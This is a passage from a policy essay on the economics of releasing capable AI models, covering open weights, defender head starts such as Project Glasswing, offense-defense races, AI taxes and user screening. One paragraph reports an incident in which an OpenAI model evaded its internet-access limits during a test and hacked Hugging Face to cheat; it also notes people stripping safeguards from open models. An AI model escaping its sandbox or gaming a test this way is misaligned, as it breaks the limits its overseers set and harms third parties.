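Moonshot may well have kept to its rule, since Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model. AISI judges that the lag between open and closed models has "broadly held" since July, while open-weight models have become more capable. A rule tied to the frontier allows this increase because its limit rises with the frontier.

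### Who can find a substitute?

These comparisons all concern models, but whether a substitute reduces the harm of a release depends on who can get it. Access is the central variable in Commey's welfare model. If a developer withholds its weights, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals can steal them, imitate the hosted model or wait for a foreign release. The volunteers and small organisations that defend most software have fewer of these options.

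Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. Someone who finds one at time *T* has access from then on, which is worth e^(−ρ*T*)/ρ when ρ is the discount rate. Averaging over all possible values of *T* gives the group's discounted access under restriction:

*A* = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Immediate release would give the group 1/ρ discounted years of access, so withholding reduces its access by the difference, which simplifies to 1/(λ + ρ). In Commey's baseline, ρ is 0.35, and λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. Withholding therefore takes 0.77 discounted years of access from the adversaries and 0.95 from the defenders. Because *A* rises with λ, restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

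Opportunistic misusers, by contrast, lack the money and skill to find a substitute, so their λ is close to zero and almost all the capability they gain from a published model is new to them. Commey models the harm they cause as a steady flow, set at 0.62 a year for weights with minimal restrictions. Hosted access removes 96% of this flow. Safeguards built into published weights remove 62%, but they also make defenders' work 13% less effective.

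The 62% may be too high. Commey reasons that safeguards deter casual users, though sophisticated users can remove them. But Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so a casual misuser can download one.

How fast do adversaries have to be before publishing the weights beats controlling access? A linear version of the model gives an answer. Take the amount by which control would win if adversaries never found a substitute, and divide it by the discounted harm that the model would let them do if they had it from the start. If this ratio, θ, lies between 0 and 1, release is better whenever the adversaries' λ exceeds

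λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

With θ at 0.6 and ρ at 0.35, the threshold is 0.525, which corresponds to an average wait of 1.9 years. If adversaries would find a substitute sooner than that on average, release is better than control. Some cases have no threshold. When opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe enough, θ is above 1 and control is better however quickly adversaries would find a substitute. When the benefits of openness are large enough, θ is below 0 and release is better even if they would never find one.

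Commey compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of the combinations. A defender-first release, which gives selected defenders the model before the public, was best in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Faster substitution by adversaries weakens the case for control, consistent with the threshold. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of combinations when their substitution speed was in the slowest quarter of its range, and in 12.9% when it was in the fastest quarter.

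Commey assumed the parameters behind the 43.6% rather than estimating them, so the figure doesn't support open weights. With wider ranges, safeguarded open weights lead controlled access by only 33.4% to 32.3%. The quantities that Commey lists as unmeasured include the time sophisticated actors need to find a substitute and the harm done by attackers whom only public release would enable.

The measured lags cannot supply these numbers, because a model's release date is not the date on which a given person can use it. But they do point to an omission in Commey's model, which has adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, even though a rival's open release reaches everyone on the same day. If comparable weights appear at a rate of two a year, in addition to each group's own efforts, adversaries lose 0.30 discounted years to withholding and defenders lose 0.33. For opportunists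 with no other route, the loss falls from 2.86 years to 0.43. In that case, restriction accomplishes little against anyone, because other developers keep publishing.

### Many small additions

Each of those other developers can make the same argument, which is the main objection to judging releases by marginal risk. Every release adds little risk to that of the ones before it, but together they may add a great deal.

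Suppose that four developers each release a model in turn, and each release adds $50 million of expected harm from misuse, for the running example's total of $200 million. A rule that permits any release adding less than $60 million of harm would allow all four. This rule fails because it ignores benefits. If the benefits also arrive in four equal steps, each release adds about $45 million of benefit and $50 million of harm, so a rule that compares the two would reject every release. A series of releases that each do more good than harm cannot end in a net loss, because the increments add up to the total, provided that someone measures each increment correctly and in order.

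The order of release is a problem when developers decide at the same time. If two developers have equally capable models and each is confident that the other is about to publish, each can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing, yet together they add the full $200 million. Marginal risk correctly measures the harm each developer adds given the other's choice, but it understates the harm they add together.

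Harm is also hard to measure correctly at release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards further, so a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm will follow. It proposes fixed triggers for repeating the comparison. Commey's suggested triggers include new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, and evidence that people have removed the safeguards. Developers cannot recall weights they have already released, but a new comparison can inform their decision about the next release.

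Another reply is to set a fixed ceiling. OpenAI's "High" threshold works this way, and a series of small steps would eventually reach it. But a ceiling prevents less harm once someone else has released a model above it. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that by September 2026 an American developer had found Z.ai's newest open model comparable at building exploits to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A developer that still refuses to publish weights at that level gives up the benefits of releasing them and prevents only the harm that misusers could not do with Z.ai's model.

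Defences may improve between releases, and if they do, later models add less harm than their test scores imply. AISI therefore treats the time by which open models lag behind closed ones as time to prepare. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, doubts that defenders can keep up, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

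## When does wide access make everyone safer?

Hospitals can use the same models as ransomware gangs. When a defender uses a model to fix software that other people also run, those people gain protection without paying for it. This is a positive externality, unlike the harm from misuse, which is a negative one. The security argument for free access depends on how large this benefit is.

### Protection that others share

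Billions of devices use wolfSSL, a free cryptography library. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would let an attacker forge security certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the flaw now has a patch. Everyone who installs the patch is safer, though hardly any of them helped find or fix the flaw.

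Such work is undersupplied. Suppose 1,000 companies use a library, repairing a flaw in it costs $50,000, and the repair spares each company $1,000 of expected losses. The repair is worth $1 million in total, but a company that pays for it alone loses $49,000. If *s* stands for the expected benefit to outsiders, the access rule becomes

*b* + *s* > *c* + *h*

and the right price for a user is *c* + *h* − *s*. For someone who maintains shared code, that can be less than the serving cost, or even less than zero. In the running example, 1,000 maintainers among the 950,000 subscribers would turn the annual loss of $19.5 million into a small gain if each of them prevented $20,000 of losses to others.

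The same problem arises when organisations' separate systems are connected. Anand et al. (2022), in *Cybersecurity and financial stability*, point out that banks rely on the same outside vendors, so one bank's access can become the "back door" to others. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed this situation in 2003 as "interdependent security". For example, two banks might each face a 20% chance a year of a direct break-in that costs $10 million. An unprotected bank also creates a 10% chance that attackers reach the other bank through the shared service. A bank can eliminate its direct risk for $2.5 million, but not the risk from the other bank.

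Each bank expects to lose $2.8 million if neither pays for protection, but would spend only $2.5 million if both did. Yet neither will pay, because protection saves a bank only $2 million if its neighbour is protected and $1.8 million if it isn't. If protection cost $1.9 million instead, each bank would buy it if the other did but not otherwise, so persuading one would be enough for both to buy it.

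Protection can also discourage further protection. *Attack, defense, and the market for protection* (Fabrizi, Lippert and Rodrigues-Neto, 2016) presents a model in which each defender is less exposed, and will pay less for its own protection, as more of the others protect themselves.

Hal Varian, another economist, showed that the shortfall depends on how people's efforts combine. Only one competent person has to find a flaw in a shared library, so giving a model to a few good teams may be enough. But if an attacker can enter a network through any of its members, the network is only as safe as its most careless member, and help has to reach that member too.

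### The argument for arming every defender

The case for broad access starts from the premise that restrictions will not keep capable models from serious attackers for long. In an opinion article for CEPA, a policy institute, the consultant Brian Williamson argues that policymakers should assume this and ask only whether defenders have such models too. Williamson's clients have included technology companies, but Anthropic made a similar forecast while it was restricting access. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have models in the class of Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro five months later.

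The second premise is that knowledge of vulnerable systems is scattered. A hospital's technicians, unlike any AI laboratory, know which old server the scanners depend on and when it can be restarted. Anthropic's own figures support this premise. Within three weeks of the launch of Claude Security, a tool that used the publicly available Opus 4.7, companies had patched more than 2,100 flaws. By the same date in May, maintainers of open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the first includes minor flaws, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

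Williamson's main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. During a security test, an OpenAI model got around its limits on internet access and hacked the site to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face could not count on OpenAI to intervene. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

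The incident shows that a safeguard can fail a defender who urgently needs help. However, GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, so the incident supports publishing models at that level more than publishing the most capable ones. A host might also have solved the problem by approving Hugging Face's security team in advance.

### Finding flaws is quicker than fixing them

Giving both sides a better model can first weaken security and then strengthen it. Suppose defenders find each flaw in a program with probability *x*, and an attacker, working independently, finds each with the same probability. If defenders fix everything they find in time, a given flaw lets the attacker in with probability *x*(1 − *x*), which rises until *x* is one half and then falls. If they fix only half of what they find in time, the probability is *x*(1 − *x*/2), which keeps rising as *x* increases.

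| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker has a way in if defenders fix all they find | Attacker has a way in if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 9% | 99.9% |

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe called the pattern in the middle column offensive-then-defensive scaling. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) build on that work in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*. They expect that attackers will often have the easier task, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting a whole system. In the last column, a model that finds nearly every flaw makes the program safe only if people can fix the flaws as fast as the model finds them.

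Software flaws take time to repair. An attacker has to find a flaw, write a program that exploits it and run it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test that it breaks nothing, publish it and wait for users to install it. The patch itself can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that working backwards from a patch to an attack once took days or weeks and now takes hours.

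### A head start for defenders

Landolt and colleagues model this race as a game. A laboratory with a new model first chooses a release window, the number of weeks when only the defender may use it. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. Under an embargo, nobody gets the model. The defender and attacker then race over one or more flaws for 48 weekly rounds. In each round, each side attempts one step on one flaw and succeeds with a probability that depends on its model. Once the attacker has a working exploit, it can do damage every week, and the damage shrinks as users install the patch. Full installation takes nine weeks, a figure based on industry data.

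If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. The average times below add up the steps for a single flaw when both sides have the same model, and include one week for the defender to publish the patch.

| Model that both sides use | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender publishes a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
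| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

A better shared model speeds up both the attacker and the defender, but the attacker gains more, and installing patches still takes nine weeks. As the model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. One unit is the damage a wholly unpatched flaw does in a week, so in either case the defender loses the equivalent of between 13 and 14 weeks of full exposure.

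If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the patch comes out before the exploit instead of after it, taking 10 weeks on average compared with 12. When Landolt and colleagues keep the attacker one generation behind throughout the game, welfare improves from −13.22 to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. Keeping the attacker behind temporarily achieves most of this welfare gain. With two flaws, the best window is 24 weeks, which improves welfare by 3.48 compared with public release.

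The 168-day window should not guide an actual release. Landolt and colleagues subtract 0.05 units of welfare for each week of delay. They chose this value from the range where a limited window was best in a trial run of the model. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 84 days. The success rates are also guesses. Five copies of GPT-5.1, playing roles such as malware analyst and compliance officer, estimated each one from benchmark results.

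Giving only defenders access for some period was best in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied the rates, depending on the pair of models. But that variation came from disagreement among the five roles, so it would not reflect an error shared by all copies of GPT-5.1. The more durable, qualitative result is that the speed of writing and testing patches affected the defender's welfare most, so a model that helped only with those steps could make wide release safer.

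The game also has a single defender, who receives the model as soon as the window opens. In practice, only some defenders get access during the window, and the rest must defend against the same attackers without the new model. Landolt and colleagues leave this problem, and competition between laboratories, to future work. A rival's release can end the window early, as Commey's model of substitutes implies.

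### Giving defenders a reason to use the time

Landolt's defender always plays its best strategy. A real company might do little with early access if other people would bear most of the losses from a breach. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) therefore combines the release window with a rule that makes the defending firm pay for harm. A bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs those it finds, while the attacker needs only one. The window gives the bank time to search while the attacker lacks the model, and liability determines how hard the bank searches.

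Gans finds that society can do better when the bank pays for only part of the harm than when it pays for all of it. Full liability gives the bank more reason to search for its flaws, but an attacker who expects quick repairs has a reason to hurry, which cancels some of the benefit. In an invented example, moving from half to full liability makes the bank spend another $3 million on defence. This would prevent $4 million of expected harm if the attacker kept the same pace, but it prevents only $2 million because the attacker hurries, so half liability is better by $1 million.

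The attacker cannot use the new model during the window, so lengthening the window does not lower the best level of liability. In Gans's main case, where the bank starts with few flaws exposed, full liability is best if the window is long enough. But delay also deprives everyone else of the model, and when that loss is large, a shorter window with partial liability can be better. Gans also finds that when a model speeds up both sides' searches, staged access is worthwhile in more situations, but the best window is not necessarily longer.

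Lam (2015) also supports partial liability, but for a different reason. Its model shows that making a firm pay for only part of the damage can produce the best outcome if the firm must also meet a minimum security standard. Gans's argument depends instead on the attacker's haste, so it is weaker for criminals who already work as fast as they can. Making the AI developer liable raises separate problems.

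### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026, was the largest public trial of staged access. It gave about 50 organisations Mythos Preview to search for flaws while the public had no access. The project included up to $100 million in usage credits, which in effect priced the model below marginal cost for users whose work protects others.

Mozilla provides the best-documented success. Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 such fixes in Firefox 148. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla had seen no flaw beyond the reach of an elite human researcher, and that its technology chief, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite".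 If Holley is right, Firefox can reach the safe end of the curve. Unlike many defenders, however, Mozilla controls its own code and pays engineers to repair it.

Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which lack those advantages, and keeps a public ledger of the results. The counts below come from Anthropic, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

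| 2026 | Possible flaws found | Recorded as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| May to June | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

VulnCheck, a security company, calls this a "staggering failure". The figure of 217 is too low as a measure of the whole project, because the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that even for open-source software, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches in September when its ledger listed 202. Most of the 37,966 findings were also not yet public. But findings rose by nearly 12,000 in two months while recorded fixes rose by 15, and that gap is hard to explain by incomplete records alone.

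Maintainers had warned of this in the spring, when some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, which is faster than the roughly six weeks for writing and testing a patch implied by Landolt and colleagues' rates for Mythos Preview. However, their game never has more than three flaws, so it doesn't include a queue, whose length can matter more than the speed of each repair when volunteers face hundreds of reports.

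Gans's model helps explain the contrast with Mozilla. The window gave the volunteers time but no payment for using it. Making them liable would probably drive many away, so payment looks more promising. Poireault (2026) reports in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* that Lightwell, a project at the IBM-owned software company Red Hat, has fixed 400 open-source flaws. Free access to a model lowers the cost of finding flaws, but the shortage in open-source software is now mainly in repairing them.

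Claude may overrate the danger of the flaws in the backlog. Garrity found that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them first, which was the purpose of the programme.

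The first group of partners included few organisations from power, water, healthcare or communications. In June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, including some from those fields, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way follows the logic of externalities, because a large supplier's repair protects every customer that installs it. A small hospital can benefit from such a repair, but the programme doesn't address flaws in software that only the hospital uses. Anthropic expected that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need access to the most advanced tools.

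It is also unclear how much of the success came from the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning known flaws into attacks (90% range: 3 to 13 months). The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, serious flaws reported by 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's main practical advantages for defenders were fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity.

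This evidence supports restricting the ability to write exploits more than it supports letting only a few partners use models to find flaws. Anyone willing to pay for the computing could have started much of the search for flaws with models already on the market.

### Does the argument extend to biology?

Corsi and colleagues note that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. A biological model can help discover both medical treatments and harmful agents. Treatments have large external benefits. Vaccination, for example, also protects unvaccinated people, so it is undersupplied for much the same reason as repairs to shared software.

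But vaccines are much slower than patches. Britain authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally quick. Someone also has to manufacture, transport and inject each dose, whereas a software patch costs almost nothing to copy. If a model reveals weaknesses in human immunity that nobody can repair in time, the share of flaws that defenders fix is close to zero. In the ten-flaw example, the attacker's chances then rise with every improvement in the model.

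A defender-only window of 24 weeks would be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, and developers often cannot design one until they know which pathogen they face. Early access would be more useful for defences that work against many pathogens, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks and filtering indoor air. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes an early-warning system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, including help with biological weapons and cyber attacks. A warning would give governments time to strengthen such defences, though improving ventilation in public buildings could take years.

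Biological attackers are also slower, since they need materials and laboratory skill. These requirements make an attack less likely, but they do not shorten the time needed to protect a population. The benefits of wide access for software security are therefore weak evidence for releasing a model that gives substantial help with pathogens.

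## Can a tax on AI use correct for misuse?

If a tax office knew how much harm each user would do, a Pigouvian tax would remove the loss from misuse. In the running example, the office would charge each misuser $2 million a year and everyone else nothing, so only the misusers would leave and the tax would raise no money. The office would not need to know what the model was worth to anyone, because each person would compare that value with a price that included the harm.

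A tax office that could identify misuse would probably report it to the police rather than tax it. A tax implies that an act is acceptable for anyone who pays, which is one reason Faivre and Cen's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* gives for not taxing privacy violations and discrimination. The objection is even stronger for AI help with nerve agents. Proposed taxes on AI use apply to things a seller can meter, such as tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Everyone would pay the same rate, whatever they used the tokens for.

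### The best uniform tax

Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out how high a uniform charge should be when users do different amounts of harm. The rule follows from asking what happens when a tax of *t* dollars rises by one more dollar. In each group *i*, some number of people *n*ᵢ stop using the model, and each of them would have done harm *h*ᵢ. Someone who stops at this point valued the model at almost exactly its price, *c* + *t*. Society loses that value but saves the serving cost *c* and the harm *h*ᵢ, a net gain of *h*ᵢ − *t*. Those who stay pay an extra dollar to the government, which is only a transfer. The total effect of the extra dollar is therefore

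Σ *n*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ − *t*)

The tax is at its best level when this sum is zero, which gives

*t*\* = Σ *n*ᵢ*h*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ

The best uniform tax is thus an average of the harms, with each group weighted by how many of its members an extra dollar of tax drives away. People who would not change their behaviour have a weight of zero, however much harm they do. Struyven (2012) explains this with road tolls in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, a set of MIT course notes. A toll that mainly removes clean cars from the road achieves less, so it should be lower.

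In the running example, each extra dollar drives away 2,500 legitimate users, who do no harm, and no misusers as long as the price is below $5,000. The best moderate tax equals the average harm done by the users driven away, which is (2,500 × $0 + 0 × $2,000,000) / 2,500, or zero.

If the tax office instead set the tax at the ordinary average, the annual loss would grow from $19.5 million to $74.9 million. Spreading $200 million of harm over 950,100 subscribers gives an average of about $210.50 each, and a tax at that level would drive away more than half of the legitimate users and none of the misusers. If the office recalculated the average a year later, it would find $472 of harm per remaining subscriber, and raising the tax to match would drive away the rest of the legitimate users.

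Diamond's rule compares only small changes in the tax. A tax of $5,000 would stop the misusers, but it would also close the market, as the earlier table of prices showed.

Diamond also considered users who care about both congestion and price. The best charge is lower still if the most harmful users ignore the price but dislike waiting. When chips are scarce, a tax that drives away legitimate users shortens the queue, and a misuser in a hurry may then send more requests. Struyven gives a two-person example in which the best charge is zero even though each person's use harms the other.

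### When misusers care about the price

Spam and cheap fraud are different because they work on thin margins. Suppose there are 50,000 potential spammers instead of the hundred misusers. The amounts they would pay for a year's use are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and each would do $300 of harm. Without a tax, 40,000 of them subscribe at a price of $20. Each extra dollar of tax drives away 500 spammers and 2,500 legitimate users, so the best tax is (500 × $300) / 3,000, or $50.

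| | 100 determined misusers | 40,000 spammers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from each | $2 million | $300 |
| Total harm without a tax | $200 million | $12 million |
| Average harm per subscriber | $210.50 | $12 |
| Best moderate uniform tax | $0 | $50 |

A tax equal to the average harm per subscriber would be far too high in the case of the determined misusers and only a quarter of the right amount in the case of the spammers.

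The $50 tax drives away 25,000 spammers and prevents $7.5 million of harm. It also drives away 125,000 legitimate users, which wastes $3.1 million. Under Diamond's rule, the $0.6 million that the departing spammers would have gained also counts as a loss, so the net gain to society is $3.75 million. A tax on spammers alone would have gained $10.4 million, so the uniform tax achieves 36% of the possible gain. Fuel taxes have a similar weakness, because cars and drivers differ. *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2018) found that even the best uniform gasoline taxes would address less than a third of the loss from pollution.

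A tax on tokens would deter spam better than a tax on subscriptions, because it grows with the number of messages. Digital Today reports that the investor Mark Cuban has proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens. If a scam email takes 500 tokens, the tax on a million such emails would be up to $250. A tax of $250 would stop a spammer who expected to make $200 from the mailing but not one who expected $10,000. Someone who used 100 million tokens to plan a single devastating attack would pay at most $50.

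### What to tax

Tokens are also hard to count. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who asks how anyone would identify a single token. The number of tokens in a sentence varies by model and language, and a provider can under-report its count. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), Irwin, Wu and Barez propose that cloud companies keep independent records and charge a standard rate when the count is in doubt.

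Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, because taxing what businesses use in production discourages investment. Korinek and Lockwood take the same position in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. Exempting businesses is sensible for raising revenue, but it would also exempt a fraudster who bought access through a registered company.

A tax on computing has a different defect, which is that the amount of computing doesn't track the value of the output or the harm it does. Irwin and colleagues point out that if a developer halves the number of calculations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, a tax on calculations also halves, although the output is worth the same. Similarly, a fraudulent email costs its victim just as much when a more efficient model writes it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes taxes on data-centre electricity, carbon emissions and the number of calculations as Pigouvian.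 That label fits when the harm comes from using energy, but it doesn't fit misuse, because a request to break into a hospital's network uses no more electricity than many harmless requests.

Revenue is easier to measure, but a tax on revenue is smallest where the model is cheapest. A 3% tax would add $2.55 to the $85 cost of a long attempt at AISI's simulated attack with Claude Opus, but only 4 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A tax on exceptional profits would affect users even less. Gordon and Patel note in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that taxing a true windfall would not discourage AI use. Such a tax would therefore raise money efficiently, but it would not discourage misuse either. Faivre and Cen suggest such taxes for large models with dangerous uses, but concede that the taxes do not distinguish good uses from bad ones.

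The most promising tax base is a model's tested ability to do harm. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for models that do well on safety benchmarks, and a government could also set higher taxes for models that do well on tests of hazardous skills. Suppose the developer in the running example also sells a version without the ability that misusers want, and 99% of legitimate users notice no difference. A $5,000 tax on the full version would keep out all the misusers and lose about $1.8 million in legitimate use, for a net gain of $178.7 million. If the remaining 1% included 1,000 software maintainers who each prevented $20,000 of losses to others, the gain would fall to $158.7 million.

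This works because the tax applies to so few legitimate users that it can be set prohibitively high. Such a tax is close to a ban on the capability, and it depends on the quality of the tests. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may learn to pass a benchmark without reducing the underlying risk. The tests would also have to cover the finished model, since Kimi K3.1 Pro could still carry out simulated attacks even though its training data had been filtered.

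### Weights that nobody sells

A tax on AI use needs a seller to collect it, and someone who runs downloaded weights at home buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues call self-hosted models a core problem for their scheme and suggest research into registers of advanced chips and hardware that reports how it is used. Such measures might reach a company with many processors, but they would not have covered the laptop that ran the MegaSyn experiment.

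Some proposals leave this gap open on purpose. Cuban would exempt open-source models and anything people run on their own devices, to avoid hindering innovation. Under a House bill of August 2026, the company that deploys an open-weight model would pay, but only if it used the model to cut workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. Criminal users such as ransomware gangs are unlikely to report and pay the tax.

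The gap also lowers the best tax on hosted use. In the spam example, suppose half of the spammers who leave the host switch to downloaded weights and do just as much damage. Each departure then prevents $150 of harm on average instead of $300, and the best tax falls from $50 to $25. If all of them switch, it falls to zero. If they do more damage with weights that no host can monitor, the formula gives a negative tax, meaning the government should subsidise hosted access.

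A government could instead tax developers when they publish a model's weights. But in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that taxes on developers do not achieve the best outcome when regulators cannot observe what developers believe about the risks.

### What current proposals are for

American politicians proposed several AI taxes in the summer of 2026. The details below come from Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) and Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* and *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

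| Sponsor | What the tax would apply to | Main use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more | Public jobs |
| Sen. Ron Wyden | Gross receipts of data-centre operators | Workers whom AI displaces |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas | Electricity in data centres, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Housing, public lands, waste clean-up and infrastructure |
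| Sen. Bernie Sanders | Half the equity of large AI companies, once | Payments to Americans |

None of these is a tax on misuse. Casar's rates would rise when unemployment exceeded 5%, regardless of the level of AI-assisted fraud. Bill Gates's call for a tax on tokens and robots and the 3% revenue tax suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are also responses to job losses. Korinek and Lockwood explicitly leave out taxes meant to correct social harms.

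Gordon and Patel observe that the aims of reducing AI use and raising revenue conflict. A tax that greatly reduces AI use leaves little to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. The conflict is greater for misuse, because the ideal tax would deter all of it and so raise nothing.

A revenue tax could still reduce misuse by funding oversight, which Faivre and Cen list as one of three purposes of an AI tax, alongside correcting harm and redistributing gains. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, was to receive at most $10 million in the 2026 budget year. A 3% tax on the $16.3 billion that Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026 would have raised $489 million. But CAISI would receive the money only if Congress set it aside for that purpose, and none of the four proposals in the table is mainly about oversight.

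### Paying for protection

A subsidy, the reverse of a Pigouvian tax, pays people for benefits they provide to others, such as repairs to shared software or safeguards on a hosted model. A safeguard that stopped half the misuse in the running example would prevent $100 million of harm a year, but the host would pay for it while the benefit went to the people it protected.

Subsidies have one large practical advantage over taxes on misuse, because maintainers who want to be paid have every reason to come forward with a patch, whereas misusers want to hide. In the earlier example of a shared library, a $49,000 subsidy would persuade one company to pay the last $1,000 of a repair worth $1 million to all the companies.

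Even a tiny tax could fund a lot of this work. A $1 tax on each subscriber in the running example would waste only $1,250, because the 2,500 people who would give up the model because of it valued it at barely more than its cost. The tax would raise about $948,000, enough for 19 repairs that each save $1 million, for a gain of about $18 million after paying for the work. But any other tax could pay for the same repairs, and the slow progress on Project Glasswing's open-source findings suggests that skilled people may be scarcer than money.

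Most proposals would subsidise AI companies' research instead. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel recommend a tax credit for safety research, incentives for consumers to buy secure products, and taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) would require participating companies to publish a safety policy, and would end the scheme after ten years unless Congress renewed it. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues that such credits are easier to pass than mandates because they impose no compliance costs on companies.

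A tax credit for research spending pays out whether or not the research makes anyone safer. A company can claim it for work it would have done anyway, or relabel ordinary product development as safety research. Eyal and Arbel complain of such "safety-washing" in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*. Paying for results, such as patches that maintainers accept or safeguards that withstand an outside test, would make this harder. Even a tested safeguard may be a poor use of the money if the model's weights are published, since anyone who downloads the model can try to remove the safeguard.

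## Can access be given only to users who mean no harm?

A tax treats every user alike, so in the running example it cannot produce the $180.5 million a year that would come from serving everyone except the 100 misusers. The seller would have to know who the misusers are to exclude them, but intent is private. Requests often don't reveal it, since a criminal and a security professional may both ask how to hack a network. Requests about biology can be ambiguous in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash.

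In economics, screening means sorting people by something the seller cannot observe. A seller can screen by verification, checking facts such as an applicant's identity, employer and purpose. Or it can screen by self-selection, offering terms that honest users accept and misusers turn down.

### Terms that sort users

Car insurers rely on self-selection. An insurer cannot see who drives carefully, but it can offer a cheap policy with a large deductible alongside an expensive one that covers every claim. Careful drivers expect few accidents, so they choose the cheap policy, and the insurer can infer from their choice that they are careful. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this kind of offer in 1976.

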